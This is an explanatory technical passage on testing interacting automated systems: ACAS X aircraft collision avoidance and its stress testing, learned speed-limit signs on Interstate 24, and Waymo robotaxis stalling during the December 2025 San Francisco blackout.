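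The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore supported a new design, ACAS X. Its version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, chooses from the same set of advisories as TCAS. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, an international standard, accepts ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS and requires it to work fully with TCAS. The European Union (2025) also accepts either system on large turbine-powered aeroplanes, so two aircraft that meet may well carry different systems.

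Both systems coordinate the same way. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address leads. It chooses its advisory first and sends the other aircraft a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The follower may then choose any advisory consistent with the message. Under the regulations of the SADC Aviation Safety Organization, a southern African body, a message remains valid for six seconds after it arrives unless the sender cancels it.

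The address is unrelated to flying, but it breaks the kind of tie that left two drones unable to choose between river banks. The aircraft don't need to have trained together, because the whole industry has agreed on the rule.

However, a message cannot make the pilots comply. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. Pilot procedures now give advisories priority over controllers' instructions.

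### A policy computed in advance

Engineers computed the ACAS X policy by solving a *Markov decision process*. This resembles the model of the flood-watching drones, but it has only one agent, which sees the whole state. In the version that gives vertical advisories, a state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, their vertical speeds, and the previous advisory. The actions are the possible advisories. A collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one.

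A method called *dynamic programming* works backwards from the moment of collision. For each state one step earlier, it averages the values of the states that each advisory could lead to and records the result. Repeating this for each earlier step produces a table with a value for every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X uses its sensors to estimate how likely each state is, weights the table's values by those probabilities, and picks the advisory with the best average. The table changes only when someone installs a new one.

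People still shaped the ACAS X policy. Holland (2013) describes a fifteen-month effort in which the developers improved the system by choosing models and penalties instead of rewriting rules.

In this model, the other aircraft accelerates at random rather than making its own decisions. Coordination messages are added later, as large penalties on forbidden advisories. Solving the model therefore doesn't show how two or three copies of ACAS X will behave together, so engineers had to test that separately.

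### Rewarding the likeliest failure

In *adaptive stress testing*, a reinforcement-learning program controls the random events in a simulator and earns rewards for making the system under test fail. It searches for the most likely path to a failure, unlike a genetic search for low rewards. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of the ACAS X collision avoidance system while working as part of its validation team.

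A failure here is a *near mid-air collision*, or near miss, in which two aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one near miss in ten is an actual collision.

The program receives one of three rewards at each step:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run has ended in a near miss;
- −d, if the run has ended without one, where d is the closest the aircraft came to each other;
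- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of the random event x in state s.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose that one near miss requires three events with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and another requires three events with a probability of 0.1 each. The first has a probability of 0.01, and its logarithms add up to −4.6. The second has a probability of 0.001 and a sum of −6.9, so the program ranks the first higher. The distance d guides the program's search until it finds a near miss. The gap between R_E and −d must be large enough, or the program will rank an ordinary flight above an unlikely near miss.

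Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as compiled software that did not reveal its internal state. But a computer's random numbers are repeatable, because the same starting number, or *seed*, always produces the same draws. The program could therefore choose a seed for each step and return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led there. It used a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*:

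1. Start the encounter from the beginning. In each situation s already in the tree, choose the seed x with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, x)). Q is the average total reward that has followed that seed, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, x) is how often the program has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and c sets its weight.
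2. Before choosing, add a new random seed if the situation has fewer than k·N(s)^α of them. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.

The search controlled only how the pilots flew, and while they were following an advisory, it controlled only their turns and changes in speed. The simulated sensors had no noise. The pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any later one.

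### Failures with two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near misses in 18. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, they found near misses in 25. These figures are not failure rates, because all the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near miss and the search was designed to find one. The other encounters may have had no path to a near miss, or the search may have failed to find it.

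Given the same computing time as Lee and colleagues' method, plain random simulation found no near misses in two-aircraft encounters. Their method clearly outperformed random testing, but they did not compare it with another guided search.

Most of the two-aircraft near misses had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but too late for the pilots to respond. In other cases, an aircraft turned very sharply, a pilot first flew against the advisory, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated towards one that was about to pass it. Lee and colleagues considered most of these cases very unlikely in practice. Issuing advisories earlier could prevent some of them, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts.

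The three-aircraft tests found a true coordination failure. For each pair of aircraft, the messages determine which one should climb and which should descend. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are eight combinations. In six of them, one aircraft should climb to avoid both others, one should descend to avoid both, and the third receives conflicting messages and stays level between them. In the other two, the choices form a circle. A should climb to avoid B, B to avoid C, and C to avoid A, so each aircraft should also descend to avoid one of the others. All three then receive the same advisory and close in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

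Each pair of aircraft has made a sensible agreement, but they can't follow all three agreements at once. Testing every pair would miss this problem, just as the pairwise severity scores in Open RAN can miss a conflict among three applications. Circles are rare in the air because the aircraft's altitudes usually suggest a consistent order. But the one that Lee and colleagues describe needed less unusual flying than their other three-aircraft example, a near miss in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. The probability densities were 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the circle and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the other example. Densities are only a rough guide to likelihood, but the first is more than a billion times the second.

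The developers already knew about the circle when Lee and colleagues reported it, but the search had found this real flaw without any hint of where to look.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the search needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is not the most likely one. Even if it finds the most likely failure path, the system can have a great many less likely paths whose combined risk may be much higher.

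### Comparing two systems on the same disturbances

A new version can be safer on average and still fail where the old one did not. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases using *differential testing*. They ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X on both aircraft and the other with TCAS on both. The program gained R_E if the ACAS X aircraft had a near miss and lost R_E if the TCAS aircraft did. It also earned more when the ACAS X aircraft came close together and the TCAS aircraft stayed far apart.

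The researchers searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. They then swapped the roles of the two systems and repeated the experiment.

| System that had to fail | Runs in which only it had a near miss | Encounters these runs came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 of 27,000 | 10 of 2,700 |
| TCAS | 39 of 27,000 | 22 of 2,700 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the 39% difference in the number of runs. The number of encounters is probably better evidence, since runs from the same encounter can be nearly identical. But even if both systems were equally easy to make fail, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 encounters would happen by chance about one time in 20. The test is more useful for explaining failures than for ranking the systems.

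ACAS X tended to fail when an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, because it alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary advisories. In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed, so by the time the pilots responded, the advisories were bringing the aircraft back together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, then crossed a third time in a near miss. ACAS X avoided this by issuing its advisories slightly earlier and not changing them.

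### The evidence behind approval

Katz and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low by flying alone would take about 2 billion hours without a collision. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so the test would last 26 years. Engineers therefore rely mainly on simulation.

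The simulations use *encounter models*, statistical models of how aircraft fly when close to each other. The American model is based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates the changes in these from one step to the next. Both parts preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

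Lee and colleagues list MIT Lincoln Laboratory's results for three sets of simulated encounters. The table gives the probabilities as near misses per million encounters.

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of US traffic | 6.0 million | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| A larger second set | 75.2 million | 436 | 363 | 17% |
| Difficult vertical chases | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

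ACAS Xa also issued about half as many alerts in another set of encounters.

Europe ran its own tests because its air traffic is different. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used a model built from more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where the records showed a TCAS advisory, the researchers removed its effect so that the model represented how the aircraft would have flown without it. They generated 9 million close encounters, the equivalent of about 30 billion flight hours. Testing different equipment and pilot behaviour took about 140 million simulations and three months of computing.

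When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS. When one pilot ignored them, it was up to 47% safer. The second result matters because real pilots follow advisories less reliably than simulated ones. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* states that pilots often do not give exactly the response TCAS is designed for. In a NASA study of ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft, Rorie (2023) found that pilots failed to comply fully with 10% to 18% of advisories in most conditions and 40% in one.

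EUROCONTROL's team concentrated on looking for measures on which ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS, noting that finding none would not prove there were none, and it found some. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was safer than ACAS Xa when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. The problem arose mainly in vertical chases, when a level-off instruction from ACAS Xa made an aircraft cross the other's altitude. Between two equipped aircraft, this happened only when ACAS Xa was the leader. Mixed pairs had the same weakness, which a single average over all altitudes would have hidden.

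ACAS Xa also missed one of the European acceptance criteria. Systems had to issue corrective advisories in at least 95% of very close encounters, but ACAS Xa did so in only 73 of 86 (85%), compared with 84 for TCAS. The original criteria made this threshold mandatory, but the standards groups accepted the result because the missed encounters involved aircraft converging very slowly and had little effect on collision risk. The test oracle was therefore partly negotiated, but regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers had an established forum for negotiating it.

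In flight tests during the development of ACAS Xa, crews flew 279 scripted encounters at safe distances, which helped engineers check their simulators and find performance problems. Airline pilots then flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that this operational evaluation led to changes in the early traffic warnings and the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither exercise was long enough to measure collision risk, but both could reveal faults that the simulators did not reproduce.

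Collision avoidance systems still need testing after they are approved. TCAS version 7.0 was already in service when investigators found that it sometimes failed to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft did not comply, as happened at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that this and another problem could together cause a collision in Europe every three years. Version 7.1 fixed both problems. Aircraft now broadcast a report whenever they issue a resolution advisory, so researchers can look for new problems in service.

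### What carries over to learned agents

Adaptive stress testing would work on agents from several owners without access to their code. Each owner would supply a finished policy, and the simulator would control all the random events, including any random choices by the policies. Unlike DisQ, the search would work with policies trained by PPO. If an owner refused to supply its policy, testers would have to replace it with a statistical model, and which failures looked most likely would depend on that model.

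Differential testing is well suited to checking updates. Testers could run the team with an agent's old release in one simulator and its new release in the other, then search for situations in which only the team with the new release fails. This would show whether retraining had introduced a failure, even if the agent's average reward had risen.

The aviation tests also had the advantage of a fixed policy, which a system of systems with many learners usually lacks. The three months of European simulation applied to one version of ACAS Xa. If ten owners each released a new policy every month, the results would be out of date long before the simulations finished. Agents that kept learning in service would have no fixed version to test.

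Standards bodies publish the avoidance logic as well as the format of the coordination messages. The American standard includes the ACAS X logic as computer code, and the European one (EUROCAE, 2023) describes its algorithms. Anyone testing one aircraft's system can therefore simulate the other's. Counting pairs that use the same system, there are only three pairings of TCAS and ACAS Xa, while ten owners with different policies would have 55. Many of those owners would also keep their policies secret, as Open RAN vendors often do.

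Encounter data may be the hardest of ACAS X's advantages to reproduce. Aircraft had been flying near each other for decades before ACAS X, and most will keep flying in much the same way. A new set of learned agents has no such history, and any data its owners collect may become unreliable when the agents change their behaviour.

Even EUROCONTROL had too little data to build a reliable model of encounters among three or more aircraft, because alerts involving two other aircraft at once make up less than 1% of those that monitors have observed. It ran no multi-aircraft simulations of this version of ACAS Xa and relied on American results. In a warehouse or a mobile network, by contrast, three or more learned agents may interact all the time.

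## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

Since 8 March 2024, 67 learned agents have controlled the electronic speed limit signs on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. The agents interact constantly, each choosing a new limit every 30 seconds for the signs on one gantry. The gantries are about half a mile apart, with 34 facing westbound traffic and 33 facing eastbound. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as the first of its kind on a real road.

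The signs' main purpose is to warn drivers before they reach the back of a queue, by lowering the speed limit in steps from 70 mph to 30. Tennessee's transportation department runs all the signs. Researchers at Vanderbilt University trained a single policy, and every agent uses a copy of it. This is not a system of systems by Maier's definition, because no sign has a separate owner. But the public record documents the agents from simulator to road, which is rare for learned systems.

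### What each sign observes and earns

Before each decision, an agent receives five numbers:

- the speed of traffic near its own sign, and the occupancy, which is the share of time that vehicles are in front of the sensor;
- the same two measurements for the next sign upstream, which approaching drivers have already passed;
- the limit that the next sign downstream, further along the road, intends to post.

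Each sign then chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The signs choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each receives its downstream neighbour's choice before making its own. The first sign has no downstream neighbour and receives the number 70 instead.

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward as a weighted sum of three terms:

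- *Adaptability*, with a weight of 0.2, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero.
- *Safety*, with a weight of 0.3, rewards a sign for stepping the limit down correctly towards its downstream neighbour's. If its limit is more than 10 mph higher than the neighbour's, the term is −2 for every 10 mph of difference.
- *Mobility*, with a weight of 0.5, is (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the traffic speed, capped at 70. It rises from 0 in stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph.

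Suppose traffic is moving at 35 mph, the downstream sign is due to post 40, and an agent chooses 60. Adaptability contributes −2, safety −1.2 and mobility about 0.19, for a total of about −3.

Much of the coordination is therefore built into the design. The fixed order determines which sign adjusts to which, as transponder addresses do for aircraft. No sign has to predict its downstream neighbour's speed limit, and the safety term rewards it for setting a compatible one.

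The researchers used a multi-agent version of PPO with centralised training. In a simulated test with two bottlenecks, agents trained this way failed to post a 30 mph limit in slow traffic about 19 times per three-hour run, compared with about 55 times for agents trained independently.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

The researchers released the policy in four steps:

1. *Training.* Eight agents learned on seven simulated miles of I-24 with one busy on-ramp. Heavy traffic built up a queue in the first hour, and lighter traffic let it clear in the second. Only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs.
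2. *Simulated tests.* The researchers copied the policy to 34 agents on 17 miles of westbound road. One scenario had two bottlenecks, and two others raised compliance to 50% and 100%.
3. *Open-loop trial.* From January to March 2024, the policy received live data from the road's radar sensors and calculated limits that drivers never saw.
4. *Closed-loop control.* On 8 March, the policy's limits went up on the signs.

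The simulated tests compared the learned policy with the hand-written rule then in use, which posted limits close to the speed of the slowest nearby traffic. Both greatly reduced sudden changes in speed along the road, which the researchers used as a proxy for crash risk. Queues were shortest with no control and longest under the old rule. At 100% compliance, the longest queue was about four times as long under the learned policy as with no control, and about seven times as long under the old rule. The simulator did not model the capacity that real roads lose when traffic breaks down, so slowing drivers could not improve the flow.

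An open-loop trial can show how a policy reacts to real data, including any bad reactions, without putting drivers at risk. On 8 January, the policy lowered its limits after a crash, although its training had included no crashes. But the trial doesn't test how the limits affect traffic. When drivers respond to a sign, they change the speeds that the sensors measure, which changes the next limits. If that loop made the limits swing up and down, much as the two programs sharing a base station swung back and forth, only closed-loop operation would reveal it.

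Later updates went through a similar process. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes about a month of testing on live data for each release, followed by an acceptance test against a checklist. The team had completed 16 releases by December 2024.

### One mask and three guards

The policy's choice passes through several fixed rules before it reaches a sign.

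*Action masking* removes forbidden choices before the agent picks one. US rules allow a limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next when traffic is slowing; limits may rise by any amount. If the next sign downstream is about to post 40, the mask removes 60 and 70, leaving 30, 40 and 50. When a sign at the back of a queue shows 30, the three signs before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60, counting back from the queue, so a driver sees the first reduced limit about a mile and a half before the 30.

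*Speed matching* keeps the posted limit believable. Suppose the policy chooses 70 mph on a crowded stretch where traffic is moving at 43 mph. The guard rounds the traffic speed up to the next multiple of ten and posts 50. It also corrects a limit of 30 that is too low for the traffic, but does not change limits of 40, 50 or 60.

A third rule caps the limit on stretches where the legal maximum is 65 or 55.

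The last guard removes a *bounce*, a single high limit between two lower ones. If a driver would see limits of 30, 60 and then 50, the guard in the 2025 paper replaces the 60 with the higher of the two outer limits, giving 30, 50, 50. In the 2024 paper it uses the lower one, giving 30, 30, 50. Neither paper explains the difference, which could be a change between releases or a misprint.

The 10 mph rule and the bounce rule are the two coordination requirements, because one sign's limit can break them only in combination with another's. Training did not guarantee that the agents would follow either rule. Although the reward penalised drops of more than 10 mph, agents without the mask still broke the 10 mph rule about once per simulated run with two bottlenecks and twice per run at full compliance. With the mask they never broke it, and this requires no formal proof about the neural network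 because the mask works whatever the network outputs.

Bounces are harder for the agents to avoid. Each agent sets its sign's limit before the upstream agent does, so it cannot determine whether that limit will end up between two lower ones. Only a check after all the limits are set can catch this reliably.

### What 98% without intervention means

By late April 2024, the system had made about 10 million decisions, affecting more than 8 million trips. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy operated without intervention from the guards up to 98% of the time. The table shows the 2025 paper's figures for the first six months.

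| Signs included | Westbound, all day | Westbound, morning peak | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, afternoon peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| All signs | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |

The figures for all signs are lower mostly for a harmless reason. The policy chooses 70 whenever the road is clear, and the guards reduce it where the legal maximum is lower. The peak-hour figures are more informative, because posting 70 on an empty road at night is an easy decision. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven even on the ordinary signs.

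None of these figures measures safety. The table counts masked decisions as the policy's own, so it leaves out masking, the safeguard that does most to coordinate the signs. The guards check only whether the limits follow the rules. A policy that always showed 50 mph on every sign would never trigger a guard and would score 100%, even though drivers approaching stationary traffic would never see a 30 mph limit.

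A more useful measure is how often drivers get the warning they need. When traffic slows below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should show 30. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using 276 cameras along four miles of the road. The learned policy gave the warning 88.6% of the time. The old rule, running in the background on the same data, would have given it 74.4% of the time. Both had false-warning rates under 2%.

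The policy also reacted to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the old rule.

### The gap between simulation and road

The researchers compared ten sets of 1,000 observations from the simulator with ten from peak hours on the road. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far, on average, the values in one set would have to move to match the other. The simulated sets were nearly alike, while the real ones varied from day to day. The distance between simulated and real sets was greater than the distances within either group.

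Part of the gap comes from differences between the training simulation and the real highway. The simulation produced no stop-and-go waves, which are common on I-24 in the morning. Its sensors reported every minute, while the real ones report every 30 seconds and the signs receive an average over 90 seconds. The 2024 paper concludes that the policy coped well with the mismatch, but its evidence is how rarely the guards intervened. The warning rate is better evidence because, as with the firefighting coordinator, good results in one setting can hide brittleness in another.

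Even the warning rate depends on which data the policy and the test use. When the researchers scored the policy with the same radar data it used to make decisions, it appeared to give 98.0% of the necessary warnings, not 88.6%. The radar averages had smoothed out short slowdowns, so the policy and its test oracle missed the same ones. Giving the policy camera data as input raised its score to 94.0% without retraining.

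### Crashes and congestion since 2023

The 2025 paper's data do not support the 26% reduction in the crash rate that its summary attributes to the signs. The study compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. At times when the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one had they been live, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. At other times they rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month to 42.3, though traffic grew by 6.6%.

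The old rule also controlled the signs for more than eight months of that second year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports in its headline that the deployment reduced crashes by 14%, but that figure covers only the times when the signs were active.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) compares each phase with the same months in earlier years.

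| Phase | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs only, June–September 2023 | −18% | −17% | 6 → 4 |
| Rule-based software, September 2023–February 2024 | −1% | 0% | 14 → 17 |
| Learned policy, March–December 2024 | −16% | −23% | 27 → 30 |

Rear-end crashes fell from 662 to 510 under the learned policy, which is encouraging because queue warnings should prevent crashes of that kind. But primary crashes had fallen just as much in the first phase, before the new software was introduced, so something else may have caused the drop. The phase figures include no comparison with other roads.

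Gu and Han (2025) made that comparison in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, using crash records from other Nashville interstates to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the speed and lane-closure signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the estimate and minor-injury crashes 10% below. They also report an 18% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes when 29 were expected, so either the count or the reduction is wrong. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell by 18% over two years, much less than the 50% in the other 2025 paper.

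This is the best evidence that the signs as a whole prevent crashes. It does not show how much the learned policy adds, because Gu and Han did not separate its effect from that of the old rule.

Gu and Han found that congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier in peak hours and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. The median westbound delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile. Traffic growth explains part of this, but Gu and Han think cautious speed limits probably contribute too. That would fit the longer queues in simulation.

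*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a traffic model to estimate that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay on a 5.6 km stretch of I-24 over several November days. The real signs are more constrained than the ideal limits, because speed matching stops them from holding traffic well below its current speed to let a jam clear.

The state did not want to turn the signs off to collect comparison data, because drivers would lose the signs' protection. Alternating weekly between the learned policy and the old rule would have kept the signs on and shown the effect of learning much more clearly.

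### A hundred cars on the same road

In November 2022, before the new signs went live, another group of researchers tested learned controllers in 100 cars on I-24. Zhang and colleagues call it the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. The researchers wanted to reduce stop-and-go waves by having a few cars brake and accelerate more gently than the drivers around them.

Some of the same researchers describe a controller they designed for this road in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024). Only one car learned during training, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The learning car observed its own speed, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and suggested speeds for the road ahead based on traffic data about three minutes old. Cars using the learned controller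 sent each other no messages.

Training one car alone avoids non-stationarity, but no learned car meets another in training. Lichtlé and colleagues tested them together afterwards by simulating eight learned cars spread among 200 vehicles. Fuel savings exceeded 15% in traffic with many stop-and-go waves. Training one car alone works here because each car helps by driving smoothly, whatever the others do. A speed limit sign, by contrast, can post a sensible limit for its own stretch of road and still break the 10 mph rule.

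The cars also need a more forceful safety guard. If a deliberately pessimistic calculation puts a car within six seconds of hitting the one in front, the guard brakes as hard as the controller is allowed to. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, it acts once the gap shrinks to 30 metres. Drivers can ignore a speed limit sign, and many do. Gu and Han found the lowest compliance in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters heading into Nashville.

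### What one owner makes easier

One owner runs the same policy on every sign and updates them all together, so testers never face a mix of old and new releases. Cross-play tests are unnecessary because each sign's partners run copies of its own policy. The state could also insist on months of open-loop testing, and federal rules and the state's own traffic managers supplied clear requirements for the signs.

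If another agency ran the next stretch of road with its own policy, some of this design would still work. The mask needs only the limit planned for the downstream sign, so the 10 mph rule would hold across the boundary however the other agency had trained its agents. The agencies would have to agree on the message format, on who decides first and on what to do if a message doesn't arrive. Removing bounces would take more cooperation because it requires the final limits from both sides.

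The signs all use the same policy, so if one misreads an unusual traffic pattern, others that encounter it are likely to make the same mistake. Neighbouring signs therefore cannot be relied on to correct the error.

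## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout, and who tests the whole

One agency runs every speed limit sign on Interstate 24. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also controls its whole fleet, but in San Francisco its cars operate alongside traffic signals, a power grid and emergency services that other organisations run. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes.

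### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also asks a remote helper to confirm that it can cross. The helper advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then usually proceeds, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo stated in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the blackout, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in requests for confirmation had created a backlog, and some cars had added to the congestion while they waited.

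Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a more detailed timeline in January. The city's transport, fire, police and emergency management departments replied in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

- *Noon.* The first signals failed. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals for the next few hours.
- *2:20 pm.* The first fire crew reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
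- *About 3 pm.* Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- *About 5 pm.* Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and helpers took longer to answer.
- *5:14 pm.* Dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then blocked. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- *5:32 pm.* Dispatchers sent firefighters to another fire, and a Waymo car blocked one of their units. A dispatcher who called Waymo for help was still on hold at 5:53.
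- *5:55 pm.* Waymo stopped offering rides.
- *6 to 8 pm.* The city received more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day.

Dispatchers spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Stopped cars also blocked public transport in at least seven places, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

The surge in requests cannot explain all of this, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge began.

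### Stops, cars and retrievals

News reports cited almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars moved by hand. Both figures are correct but easy to misread.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside assistance. It had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so the average was about 1.9 stops per car. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic or another stationary vehicle.

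More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That leaves at most 63 that ended with someone retrieving the car, and SFCTA gives 63 as a minimum. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way, so fewer than 63 may have been obstructing traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but city records show at least four such incidents.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell from these totals how much harm the stops did, because they count a two-minute stop the same as a 40-minute stop. City records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but SFMTA warns that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

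### Many cautious cars and a few helpers

Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car, but it causes trouble when hundreds of cars ask the same small group of people at once. Waymo has not disclosed how many helpers it had, so the following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose 800 cars share 10 helpers and each request takes one minute to answer, so the team can handle 10 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help every two hours, which makes about seven requests a minute, and most cars get an answer almost immediately.

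Now suppose that in a blackout each moving car needs help every 40 minutes. The fleet starts by making 20 requests a minute, twice as many as the helpers can handle. The queue passes 200 cars within half an hour. It then grows more slowly, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If W cars are waiting, the others make (800 − W)/40 requests a minute, and the queue stops growing when

(800 − W)/40 = 10, which gives W = 400.

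Half the fleet is then stationary. Each car drives for 40 minutes, waits for 40 minutes and then drives again.

Ten helpers can keep only 400 cars moving in these conditions, however many cars the company owns, so a fleet of 1,600 would have 1,200 stopped. The blackout would barely affect a fleet of 300, which would make 7.5 requests a minute. The real rule seems to have had a similar history, since Waymo introduced it during its early deployment and reports that it worked in smaller outages.

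Ending the rides would not clear the streets quickly either. The helpers would need 40 minutes to work through 400 waiting cars, and many of those cars would meet another dark signal on the way to the depot. This delay may be why the city received the most reports after 5:55 pm.

A test with one car would miss the problem, because the car would reach a dark signal, ask for help, get an answer within a minute or so and cross safely.

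### A borderline coordination failure

Each car's decision to wait was reasonable on its own, but together these decisions caused harm, which resembles a coordination failure. A weakness in each car also contributed, because a car that could cross every dark signal without help would never have joined the queue. The slow hotline was a separate problem between Waymo's staff and the city's.

There is no public evidence that multi-agent training caused any of this. In its two accounts of the blackout, Waymo does not describe how it trained the driving software, and it attributes the backlog to a confirmation rule that it chose. The case is useful because learned agents could easily share a similar fallback. A safety guard that calls a person whenever a policy is unsure might pass every single-agent test but fail when a whole fleet becomes unsure at once.

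### Waymo's changes and later record

Since the blackout, Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less help. Waymo's director of product management told a city hearing in March that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency.

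Sending fewer requests is a better fix than hiring more helpers because it still works as the fleet grows. But it removes a human check, so it relies on the cars judging dark intersections well and on someone marking the right region promptly. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of helpers to cars, how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

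Waymo's crash record looks good. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet there grew. But a car can stand still in front of an ambulance without crashing, so a test oracle that counted only crashes would have passed much of what went wrong in the blackout.

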